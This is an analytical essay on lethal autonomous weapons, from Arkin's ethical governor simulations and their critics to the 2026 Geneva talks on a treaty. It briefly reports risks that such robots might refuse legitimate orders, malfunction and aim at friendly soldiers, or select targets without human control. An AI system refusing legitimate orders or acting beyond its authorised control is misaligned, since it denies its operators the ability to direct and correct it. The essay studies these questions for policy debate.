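In July 2006 an American drone photographed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters standing in rows at a funeral in Afghanistan. American forces decided not to attack because their rules prohibited strikes on cemeteries. Arkin's group simulated a similar case, in which a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a cemetery inside an area where it may attack, and its control software proposes to fire.

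The governor first receives the information that the target is an identified group of enemy soldiers, inside the permitted area and close to a cultural landmark. It then checks the prohibitions, one of which forbids attacks on cultural property. The programmers had classified the cemetery as cultural property, so the prohibition applies. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the operator, without checking the obligations or choosing a weapon.

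The program had a rule about landmarks but none about funerals, so Moral Machines' *Guilty robots make it into NYT* (2009) credits it with too much when it describes the robot as holding fire because the soldiers are at a funeral and fighting would violate international law. The landmark rule would not have protected the same men if they had buried their friend in an unmarked field. The rule was also stricter than the law quoted in the program, which forbids attacks on cultural property itself. The programmers translated this into a ban on attacking anyone nearby. Few people would complain about this mistake because it is on the side of caution, but it shows how much depends on whoever translates law into code. Arkin and his colleagues agreed that this job carries great responsibility.

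In a harder case, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The target has an importance of 2, so the governor allows only low civilian harm. It rejects every aiming point that would damage the hospital or the flats, and selects one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi.

The program's search for a weapon is flawed because it starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that keeps civilian harm within the limit. Here it chose a 500-pound bomb, which had a 90% chance of stopping the convoy and could kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away. The drone also carried four small missiles, each with a 20% chance of stopping the convoy and a radius of only 20 feet. If the chances are independent, firing all four would stop the convoy 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴) and might well spare the taxi.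 The program never compared the two options, though a commander who did could reasonably prefer the bomb. This is a problem for Arkin, who wanted to follow Walzer's principle of *double intention*, which requires an attacker to try to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible and to accept some sacrifice in doing so.

All of this happened in simulation. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists prototypes of the governor and the other components, which his group tested in its own mission-planning software. The simulated drone did not have to work out from a blurred picture whether the men at the cemetery were soldiers, and Arkin's group acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. The demonstrations therefore show only that the program can apply its rules when given the right facts. According to *Communications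 of the ACM*, it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the system, and Arkin had found the idea "a hard sell" at first.

### Guilt and the commander's checklist

Arkin expected the governor to make mistakes, so he added an *ethical adaptor*, which restricts the robot after it has done harm. The adaptor calculates a level of "guilt" from the harm, including civilian casualties and damage to civilian property. As the level rises, the robot switches to less destructive weapons or stops fighting. Arkin chose guilt over other moral emotions, such as shame and compassion, because guilt can involve condemning a particular act and can lead to better behaviour.

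The adaptor could stop a robot from repeating some mistakes, but it depends on the same sensors that caused them. If the robot mistook a farmer for a fighter before it fired, it will probably count him as a dead fighter afterwards and register no guilt, so someone else would have to tell it about the mistake.

The *responsibility advisor* is Arkin's reply to Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes. Before a mission, the operator has to read each obligation that could lead the robot to kill, see the reason for it, and tick a box to accept it. The program also shows how ethics experts have judged similar missions. Arkin and his colleagues thought this would make it clear who was responsible, but they conceded that it would be naive to expect it to solve every problem.

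After a massacre, investigators could use the checklist to find out who had approved which order. But an officer with ten minutes before a launch may tick the boxes without reading them, as people do with contracts every day. Even a careful officer would be accepting only the rules, and most surprises come from how a robot applies them to situations nobody imagined.

The advisor also handles overrides. Arkin and colleagues say a robot should refuse unlawful orders and never set aside the laws of war on its own. But they let a human commander override a prohibition in the face of what Walzer calls an "imminent catastrophe", after the robot has warned him and he has accepted responsibility. This makes the robot's refusal much weaker than a soldier's, because a commander who wanted to massacre a village would only have to confirm the override.

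The governor could also be used without an autonomous weapon. It can only veto attacks, so an army could attach it to a drone that a person controls, and the drone would fire only if the person ordered it and the governor didn't block it. Arkin's own aims for the project included warning commanders about the ethical consequences of their decisions. The fair comparison is therefore between an autonomous robot with a governor and a soldier with one, and the soldiers' survey offers no reason to expect the robot to act more lawfully. Arkin could answer that war is becoming too fast for people to approve each shot, which is true when a missile is ten seconds from a ship. But when a drone has been circling a funeral for an hour, its operator has time to decide whether to fire.

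### What people said they would accept

Arkin's project also included an online opinion survey. Moshkina and Arkin (2007) analysed 430 responses in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. Of the respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap, and the other 116 counted as the general public. The typical respondent was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology. Only 11% of respondents were women.

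The survey asked whether it was acceptable to use a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, or an autonomous robot in six roles, including direct combat and guarding prisoners. The figures are the percentages of respondents who agreed.

| Role and respondents | Soldier | Controlled robot | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all roles, everyone | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Average of all roles, general public | 80% | 70% | 43% |
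| Average of all roles, policymakers | 92% | 82% | 62% |
| Reconnaissance, everyone | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control, everyone | 78% | 54% | 30% |

Respondents minded autonomy much less when the robot's job was to observe, but 56% rejected the idea of an autonomous robot taking human life. This matters for Arkin's condition because the survey told people to assume that robots would follow the same laws of war as soldiers, and over half still thought that equal lawfulness was not enough. Some may have wanted robots to do better than soldiers, since 66% favoured higher ethical standards for robots. Others may have objected to such killing however lawful it was, and the figures don't separate the two groups.

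The percentages are weak evidence of what the public at large thought, because the respondents chose themselves. Moshkina and Arkin advertised through robotics newsletters and conferences, magazine articles, online groups and Arkin's own web page, and most people had to request a link. They also wrote to 268 state legislators and members of Congress, of whom 13 replied. Another 87 people began the survey but left out information needed for the analysis. Many of them stopped at the first questions about lethal robots, and Moshkina and Arkin suspected that the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, some of the people most opposed to armed robots dropped out, and the true level of acceptance was probably lower. Moshkina and Arkin knew about these problems and ran statistical tests only on the roboticists, whom they had reached more systematically.

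### Sharkey's objections

Noel Sharkey thought that Arkin's robots would fail at the first step, working out who is a civilian. In *Killing Made Easy*, he points out that a programmer can easily write "if civilian, do not shoot", but has no definition of "civilian" that the program could use. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to certain categories of fighter. Lawyers can apply this definition, but a robot can't tell from camera images that someone is *not* a member of a militia.

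Even with a precise definition, a robot would need sensors that could apply it. Sharkey thought that the cameras, lasers and heat sensors of the time could tell a robot that something was a human being, or at least an animal, and not much else. British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by putting up their hoods. Where fighters don't wear uniforms, a soldier has to guess what people intend. Sharkey's examples include insurgents burying their dead, and children forced to carry empty rifles, whom a robot would shoot even if it recognised rifles perfectly.

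Even a good classifier can do badly when civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Suppose 10 fighters and 190 civilians are in a market, and a robot labels 90% of each group correctly. It will identify 9 fighters, but it will also label 19 civilians as fighters, so about two-thirds of the people it labels as fighters will be civilians. Even if it labelled 99% of the civilians correctly, it would still mistake about two of them for fighters. A threshold that works on a road with few civilians can therefore lead a robot to mislabel many civilians in a town.

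Arkin answered that a robot can wait before shooting because it has no life to protect. Under the same protocol, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and a robot can apply this rule more generously than a frightened young soldier. It can move closer for a better look and shoot only after the other person has. He also thought that sensors would eventually become good enough, and that robots only had to do better than soldiers, who also misjudge people's intentions.

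This is a good answer if armies are willing to lose robots, but a story Sharkey tells suggests they are not. The SWORDS robots that the US Army sent to Iraq reportedly cost $200,000 each. American special forces joked that they should be called TVR, for "Taliban Re-supply Vehicle", because a fighter could hide until one rolled past, tip it over and take its machine gun. If a robot always let the enemy shoot first, its gun would be even easier to take. Its owners would be under pressure to lower the threshold for firing, and civilians would lose much of the protection that Arkin had promised them.

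Proportionality is harder for a robot than distinction. Sharkey divides it into an easy problem, choosing the weapon and aiming point that will do the least harm, and a hard one, deciding whether the attack is worth the harm that remains. Arkin's program attempts the easy problem and handles the hard one by looking up a person's earlier decision in a table.

Armies already do something similar. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any air strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. But that number only determined who had to judge whether the attack was proportionate, and a strike that would kill five people for no good reason was still unlawful. Arkin's table replaces the judgment itself, and it can become out of date during a mission. If a mortar crew shelling a town runs out of ammunition, attacking it at once becomes less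 valuable. A soldier who notices can reconsider, but the robot will keep using the importance assigned before take-off unless a programmer foresaw the change.

### The report for the Navy

In December 2008 three philosophers and engineers gave the US Navy a broader assessment, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), which adopted Arkin's aim. They thought a robot needed only to behave better than people do on the battlefield, above all by committing fewer war crimes, even if it wasn't perfectly ethical. Because soldiers break the rules so often, they considered this "a low standard to satisfy", though a very important one. A robot could meet it by obeying the laws of war and the rules of engagement, or by acting ethically in the particular situations where an army used it.

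The second option is more realistic. A robot that hunts submarines in the open ocean will meet hardly any civilians, so it has little need to recognise them. But success there would not show how well the robot would do in a city, where Asaro expected armies to want robot soldiers most.

Lin, Bekey and Abney also listed risks unrelated to whether a robot understands the law. An enemy might capture or hack the robot, or it might malfunction or refuse a legitimate order. They hoped that robots would discourage atrocities by recording and reporting what soldiers did, but they also worried that soldiers would stop trusting a unit with such a robot in it. Both the hope and the worry seem justified, given how few Marines said they would report a comrade.

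They also worried that Congress's deadlines for unmanned vehicles would rush the work. The Pentagon's long-term plan for unmanned systems, published in 2007, did not contain the word "ethics". Their 2009 article described early reports that SWORDS robots had pointed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command. Later reports denied this but acknowledged malfunctions during development. The full facts never became public, but the episode shows that an ordinary fault, such as a loose wire, could make a robot fail Arkin's test.

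### Lawful robots and easier wars

A robot army could obey every rule of combat and still do great harm if it led governments to fight more wars. "How Just Could a Robot War Be?" (Asaro, 2008) examined this possibility. In just war theory, the decision to go to war is judged separately from how the war is fought, and Arkin's governor affects only the latter.

Asaro asked how autonomous machines might affect the decision to go to war. Robots would reduce the political damage that governments suffer when their soldiers die. A machine might also start a war by accident, perhaps by firing across a border, and the other country would have to guess whether the attack was deliberate. In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, 69% shared the first worry, saying that robots would make it easier to start wars, and the Navy report listed it as a risk.

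The usual reply is that anything that protects soldiers has the same effect. Helmets, field hospitals and long-range artillery all reduce deaths on the side that has them, and nobody suggests taking away soldiers' helmets to discourage their governments from going to war. Asaro recognised that the complaint applies to other military technology too. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser made a stronger version of the point, arguing that a commander wrongs his soldiers if he makes them take risks that serve no purpose. If a robot could do a justified job equally well, sending a person to discourage some future war would use that person's life as leverage.

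The reply shows that the objection isn't specific to robots, but it doesn't show that the effect is small. A helmet reduces a soldier's risk, while a robot can remove it altogether, and this could change how a government has to justify a war. In June 2011 the Obama administration argued that it did not need Congress's approval to continue its operations in Libya, because they did not amount to "hostilities". One of its reasons was that there had been no American casualties and no serious threat of any. The example supports both sides. Removing the risk made the war easier to continue, but this did not require robots, since the campaign used piloted aircraft as well as drones.

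Easier wars are not always worse, either. In 1994 the American government stayed out of Rwanda during the genocide, partly because 18 of its soldiers had died in Mogadishu the year before. With robots it might have been more willing to intervene. The objection therefore depends on whether governments would fight these easier wars mostly to rescue people, and history gives little reason to expect that. The objection doesn't refute Arkin's claim about how robots would behave in battle, but it means that his condition, like Simpson and Müller's comparison of risks, should also count deaths in attacks that would not have happened without robots.

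### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A direct test of Arkin's hypothesis would put soldiers and robots in the same situations and count the unlawful attacks by each. No army appears to have published one.

The closest project is Arkin's own, funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a score for how ready a weapon is to act lawfully. Testers would simulate many variations of a mission and give the weapon a 0 if its proposed use was illegal, a 1 if it met the legal minimum as defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers for exceeding that minimum. Letters would record abilities the law doesn't require, such as an A for trying to reduce civilian deaths further. One of their examples is the convoy between the hospital, the flats and the taxi.

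Arkin and colleagues describe a method and report no results. They now also want weapons to take account of three things missing from the 2007 design: honour, a population's feelings after the war, and hard choices such as whether to shoot an armed child when the law allows it. But the score compares a weapon with a legal minimum, not with soldiers, so even a high score would not show that the weapon behaves better than soldiers do.

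Jindal and colleagues' civilian tests of language models offer some indirect evidence against Sharkey's complaint that robots lack common sense about people. But GPT-5 did much worse with videos than with text, and a weapon has to work from video. The tests also concerned kitchens and factories, where there are no fighters disguised as farmers and nobody tries to fool the camera.

Developers' claims are mostly about accuracy. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that software for steering Ukrainian drones over the last stretch of their flight could raise their success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. If that is right, it is a big military improvement, and fewer stray drones may also mean fewer accidental deaths. But the pilot has usually chosen the target already, and the success rate measures how often the drone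 hits that target, even if it is an ambulance.

Reports from the battlefield describe a few weapons that go further. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, which had examined captured drones, and it doesn't include how often the V2U picks the wrong target. Soldiers have few chances to collect such figures during a war, and armies have little reason to publish them.

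The evidence about people is better. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson for months, killing almost 150. The operators could see whom they were attacking on live video. This supports Arkin's view that human soldiers set a low standard, and that their violations often have causes other than failing to recognize civilians. A working ethical governor would have blocked many of those attacks, but an army that lets its operators hunt civilians is unlikely to install one.

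## From conditions to a proposed ban, 2009–2026

Some critics think robots should not kill people, even if someone is accountable for every death they cause and they break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. If these critics are right, no condition would make such weapons acceptable, and states should ban them. Several academics who held this view became campaigners, and in November 2026 governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

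### The argument from dignity

Asaro's *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) appeared in the Red Cross's journal six years after his essay on robot ethics. He argued that soldiers, armies and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged that particular use to be legitimate. He drew on the idea of a fair trial, where a defendant can dispute the facts or argue that a rule doesn't suit her case, and somebody has to be capable of understanding her. Nobody holds a trial before a firefight, but Asaro argued that a killing is arbitrary unless someone who could understand such reasons has considered them, which a machine doesn't do when it fires because a man matches enough features on a list.

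In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took a similar argument to governments in a report to the Human Rights Council. He conceded that robots would not kill out of panic or revenge, that they do not rape, and that they might even save lives on average. But he argued that if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, no level of technical skill could make it right. Heyns thought that a person who decides to kill has to take in what will be lost, and may hesitate. Machines, he wrote, "lack morality and mortality", so they cannot grasp what someone loses by being killed.

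Heyns recommended that every country halt the testing, production and use of these weapons until states had agreed on rules for them. He did not propose a ban. Arkin, who still hoped to build lawful robots, supported the halt.

The argument's claim about machines, that no existing weapon understands death, is easy to accept. Its moral claim is much more controversial: that killing someone without this understanding treats him as a mere thing, and that no number of saved lives could justify doing so.

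### Missiles, bombers and villagers

A missile does not understand anything either, and few people think missiles violate dignity. Asaro could answer that the person who fires the missile understands what she is doing. A gunner who shells a bridge can think about the sentries on it. On this view, the weapon doesn't need to understand death, as long as some person has considered the killing.

This is a good answer, but it makes the argument a matter of degree, strongest when the person who launches the weapon knows least about who will die. An officer who sends a drone to attack any tank in a certain valley has also thought about killing tank crews, although she doesn't know which ones or when. In the Second World War, bomber crews who dropped bombs through cloud knew even less about whom they would kill. If the officer violates her victims' dignity, the bomber crews did too, which many people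 would accept if the target was a city.

In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued that for people who live in terror of bombing, it makes no difference to their dignity whether the aircraft has a pilot on board, a remote pilot or no pilot. A human killer doesn't guarantee respect either. The Russian drone operators who hunted civilians around Kherson presumably understood that they were taking human lives. One can reply that they could at least have held back, as the soldiers in Walzer's stories did, but this argument appeals to mercy, so its strength depends on how often soldiers show it.

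Vincent Müller, who had written the reply to Sparrow with Simpson, went further in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016). He argued that such robots would probably reduce the suffering in war. Suppose 1,000 villagers live along a road used by convoys. Soldiers guarding the convoys would kill 20 villagers by mistake, and robots would kill 10. Nobody knows in advance who will die, so each villager's risk is 2% with soldiers and 1% with robots. Most villagers would probably choose the robots. If the army used soldiers out of respect for human dignity, it would find that choice hard to explain to the families of the ten additional villagers killed.

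A defender of the dignity argument can say that people's preferences don't settle what an army may do to them. Many people would think it wrong for police to torture suspects, even if this halved the murder rate and every citizen gained from it. But torture is wrong mainly because of what the torturer does to his victim, and the torturer may understand very well what he is doing. If a villager is shot by mistake, the same thing is done to him whether a soldier or a robot shoots him.

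Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who had written with Noel Sharkey about robots that care for old people, reviewed the debate in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019). She pointed out that "dignity" has several meanings and that other weapons can violate it too, and advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on the dignity argument alone. This seems right. The argument also supports a narrower ban than some people suppose. It applies only to weapons that attack people, because a gun that shoots down incoming rockets does not threaten anyone's dignity.

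### What the public thinks

Many people say they share the conviction behind the argument. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter had the polling company YouGov question 1,000 Americans, of whom 55% opposed autonomous weapons and 26% supported them. In late 2020 and early 2021, Ipsos polled about 19,000 adults in 28 countries, of whom 62% opposed the use of these weapons, 21% supported it and the rest were unsure. Asked to pick their reasons, two-thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill because this would cross a moral line, and 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable.

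Campaigners paid for the Ipsos poll, and people who answer online surveys in poorer countries tend to be richer and better educated than the general population. The poll is still much better evidence than Arkin's survey, whose respondents were self-selected. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cites a newer survey in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. That figure is less informative than it looks because the Future of Life Institute, which published the survey with the polling firm Dynata, wants such a treaty, and because it is easier to support controlling a weapon than banning it.

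Experiments give a better idea of what would change people's minds. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz gave groups of Americans different descriptions of the same kind of weapon. Opposition was lower among those he told that other countries were developing it, or that it would protect American troops. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, examined worries about errors, responsibility and dignity in a large sample of Americans, whose attitudes depended heavily on whether they thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

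This is somewhat at odds with the Ipsos poll, in which two-thirds of opponents chose the moral line as a reason. Perhaps people readily endorse that reason when a pollster offers it but care more about accidents when judging a particular weapon. If so, a government that could show its robots were accurate might win over a fair part of the public, at least in the United States.

### From a committee to a campaign

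In September 2009 Noel Sharkey, Asaro, Sparrow and Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They wanted states to discuss a ban on armed autonomous machines. Their agenda also included limits on the range of remote-controlled weapons, and bans on robot weapons in space and on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles. A year later they held a workshop in Berlin, where a majority of participants voted for a statement that machines should not decide on the use of force.

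The committee had good arguments but few other resources. Human Rights Watch knew how to get a treaty because it had campaigned against landmines and cluster bombs. On 19 November 2012, it published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, calling on states to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. The report argued that robots would be unable to follow the laws of war, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they did, and that they would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing.

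Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Sharkey was one of its best-known speakers. By December 2021 it had about 180 member organisations, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The campaign rejected the kind of national-security exception that the British principles of 2010 had allowed.

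Campaigning required the academics to fit their arguments on a banner, without the qualifications a long philosophy paper allows. "Machines should not decide who lives and dies" works well as a slogan, even though the dignity argument behind it is weaker than the practical case about errors. The name "killer robots" also has a drawback, since it makes people think of the *Terminator* films. A News explains that a weapon is autonomous because of what it does, and that it may look like an ordinary drone.

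### Meaningful human control

In 2013, Article 36, a British group in the campaign, suggested that states could try to agree on how much control people must keep over a weapon, instead of on how much autonomy is too much. The group called this *meaningful human control*. The idea appealed to people with different objections to autonomous weapons, including those who cared about dignity, those who worried about the responsibility gap and lawyers who wanted careful attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, was still using the phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), midway through the November 2026 conference.

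The word "meaningful" excludes token control. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but does not know what he is attacking. Article 36 later listed what meaningful control requires: a weapon that behaves predictably, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, time to step in, and a system for holding people to account.

Noel Sharkey distinguished five levels of control over an attack:

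1. A person considers a target before starting the attack.
2. The program offers a list of targets, and a person chooses one.
3. The program chooses a target, and a person has to approve it.
4. The program chooses a target, and a person has a short time to stop the attack.
5. The program chooses a target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

He accepted the first level, and the second if the person has time to think. He rejected the other three, even the third, which is what people usually mean by a human in the loop and may seem strict. People tend to trust what a computer tells them, especially in a hurry. For example, the Patriot system that shot down a British Tornado needed its crew's approval to launch, and the crew gave it.

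In April 2024 the magazine +972 published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used artificial intelligence to identify terrorists and described the program as a database. If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the attacks, and a rule against autonomous weapons would not have applied to it. A rule requiring meaningful control would have applied, because an officer can't find out much about a target in 20 seconds.

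The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people who designed and deployed it. A commander wants her drone to hold its fire if the enemy surrenders, so a drone that can't recognise a surrender fails this condition even though she launched it herself. *Tracing* requires that investigators be able to trace the outcome to at least one person who understood what the system could do and knew that she was responsible for it.

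On this account, a drone that chooses its own targets could be under meaningful human control if it were good enough at recognizing surrenders, hospitals and children, and if its commander understood it well. Campaigners might not like that conclusion. Sharkey's levels exclude such a drone, and anyone who accepts the dignity argument would object to it however competent it was. States that agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" can therefore still disagree about which weapons it permits.

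### The American alternative

The US Defense Department adopted its own standard on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out. The department had started work on it well before then, so it was not a reply. Directive 3000.09 requires the designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 revision kept that phrase.

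The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before the department develops them, and again before anyone uses them. It does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. Some weapons are exempt, such as guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles under a person's supervision, provided the guns don't target people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

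The two standards give different results for the officer who sends a drone to hunt tanks in a valley. Suppose it searches for six hours, out of radio contact. Under the directive, studying the valley and choosing the drone before launch may be all the judgment she needs to exercise, as long as her superiors had approved the weapon. Under Article 36's standard, she would also have to know what else in the valley the drone might mistake for a tank, and whether she could still stop it if refugees arrived in the third hour. In 2018 American diplomats told other governments that "appropriate" had no fixed meaning and that the right level of judgment could vary with the weapon, the place and the task.

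The directive's one real advantage is that it names the officials who have to sign. Campaigners have never had an office that could refuse a weapon. But the same department writes the rule, applies it and decides when to waive it. If war gets faster, the appropriate level of human judgment could shrink to very little, and the department could still say it had followed the directive.

### Reported battlefield use

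The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from Libya. In March 2021 a panel monitoring the UN arms embargo reported that drones had attacked retreating forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar the year before. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives, and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Newspapers soon described the attack as the first time a robot had hunted people down by itself.

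The report does not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, or explain how the panel knew whether the drones were choosing targets or following an operator's commands. The manufacturer said that its drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button. So somebody probably used the drone in battle, and it may have been able to pick targets, but there is no public evidence that it did.

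The second case is from Ukraine. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that Saker, a Ukrainian company, said its Scout drone had carried out a few attacks without a human operator. The drone's software could recognise 64 kinds of Russian military equipment. This claim is more direct, but it comes from the company that sells the drone.

Three years later the experts still disagreed about whether fully autonomous weapons had been used. International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* relays a report by the German news agency DPA that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. In *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, activists say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. Outsiders can't easily settle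 this, because a drone that finishes its attack after losing radio contact looks the same from the ground whether a pilot or the software picked the target. Only the drone's records would show who or what chose it, and the explosion usually destroys them.

### Geneva, 2014–2026

The campaigners wanted a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add separate rules for particular kinds of weapon. The treaty's members had set a precedent in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in war. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

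Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the members agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, and held three between 2014 and 2016. They then set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2019 they accepted a list of principles, including one that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

The review conference of December 2021 was supposed to decide what to do next. Stern reported that Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules, so the conference sent the subject back to the experts. The American delegation preferred a non-binding text, and Russia did not want to restrict itself in advance. The campaign called the conference a dead end and suggested that willing states go ahead without the others. The experts' new instructions, quoted in United Nations (2022), were to "consider proposals and elaborate,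 by consensus, possible measures".

In 2023 the members told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, this was the group's first three-year mandate, and the members hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025.

Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty went to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. A year later it passed Resolution 79/62, which arranged consultations in New York, by 166 to 3. Neither resolution is binding, but the votes showed that few governments were willing to oppose them.

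### The elements of September 2026

The experts agreed on their elements on Friday 4 September 2026, in the last week of their last session. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, calling the text a "monumental result". At the same meeting, Austria's delegate said it was well below her government's expectations and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

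*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), in Japanese, gives the fullest public summary of the elements. They cover weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and that may kill. They exclude cases in which the person who plans or carries out an attack decides on the specific target and time. States should keep these weapons under a responsible human command, limit their targets and the area and duration of their use, and make it possible to switch them off where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and operators' excessive trust in the machine. The elements also say that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, a principle that Asaro and Bryson had wanted stated officially.

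The group did not agree on any specific ban. The ICRC wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict, but the text includes neither prohibition. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* adds that the text contains no requirements for traceability, predictability or reliability, and does not cover programs that pick targets for people to attack, as in Gaza. The elements also leave out the conclusion of the dignity argument, so a state could accept all of them and still build a machine that hunts soldiers, as long as its commander had set sensible limits.

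Russia welcomed the report at the September meeting but said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate agreed that human control was important but said each state should decide what form it takes. This position is even looser than the American directive, which specifies whose approval American officials need.

### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution that called on the treaty's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine countries, including China, abstained, and five voted against: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. That call did not mention a ban, and the resolution did not say that the instrument had to be binding, although some reports treated the result as 163 votes for a ban.

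Governments arrived with several plans, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the final decision:

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
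| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The American government argued that states could put a non-binding text into practice without waiting to ratify it, and could change it as the technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new law. The seven countries replied, in effect, that states had discussed the subject long enough and could settle their remaining disagreements while they negotiated. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots also wanted a one-year deadline. According to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Britain, Germany and France took a middle position, proposing negotiations that would leave open whether the result was binding.

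On the first day Russia blocked the agenda, demanding that observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other country supported the demand. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so it could not carry out the treaty review it had met for.

The members reached a decision early on Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Løvold works for an organisation that wants a treaty. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to reporters that some delegations had objected to the word, but didn't name them. The final document instead tells the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have two years, and in 2028 they must recommend whether the members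 should adopt it as a "binding protocol".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). She admitted that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had decided only to talk for a fourteenth year.

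Both sides have a point. The experts had already been told to "elaborate" something in 2021, so the verb is not new, but what they must produce has become more definite each time, from measures to elements to an instrument. The mandate's content is less encouraging for supporters of a ban. The instrument is to set out how the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how armies can follow them, while the experts will only *consider* whether the law needs to be developed further. Their starting point is therefore much closer to Arkin's condition than to Heyns's argument, because under it a robot that kills lawfully is acceptable unless the members later agree otherwise.

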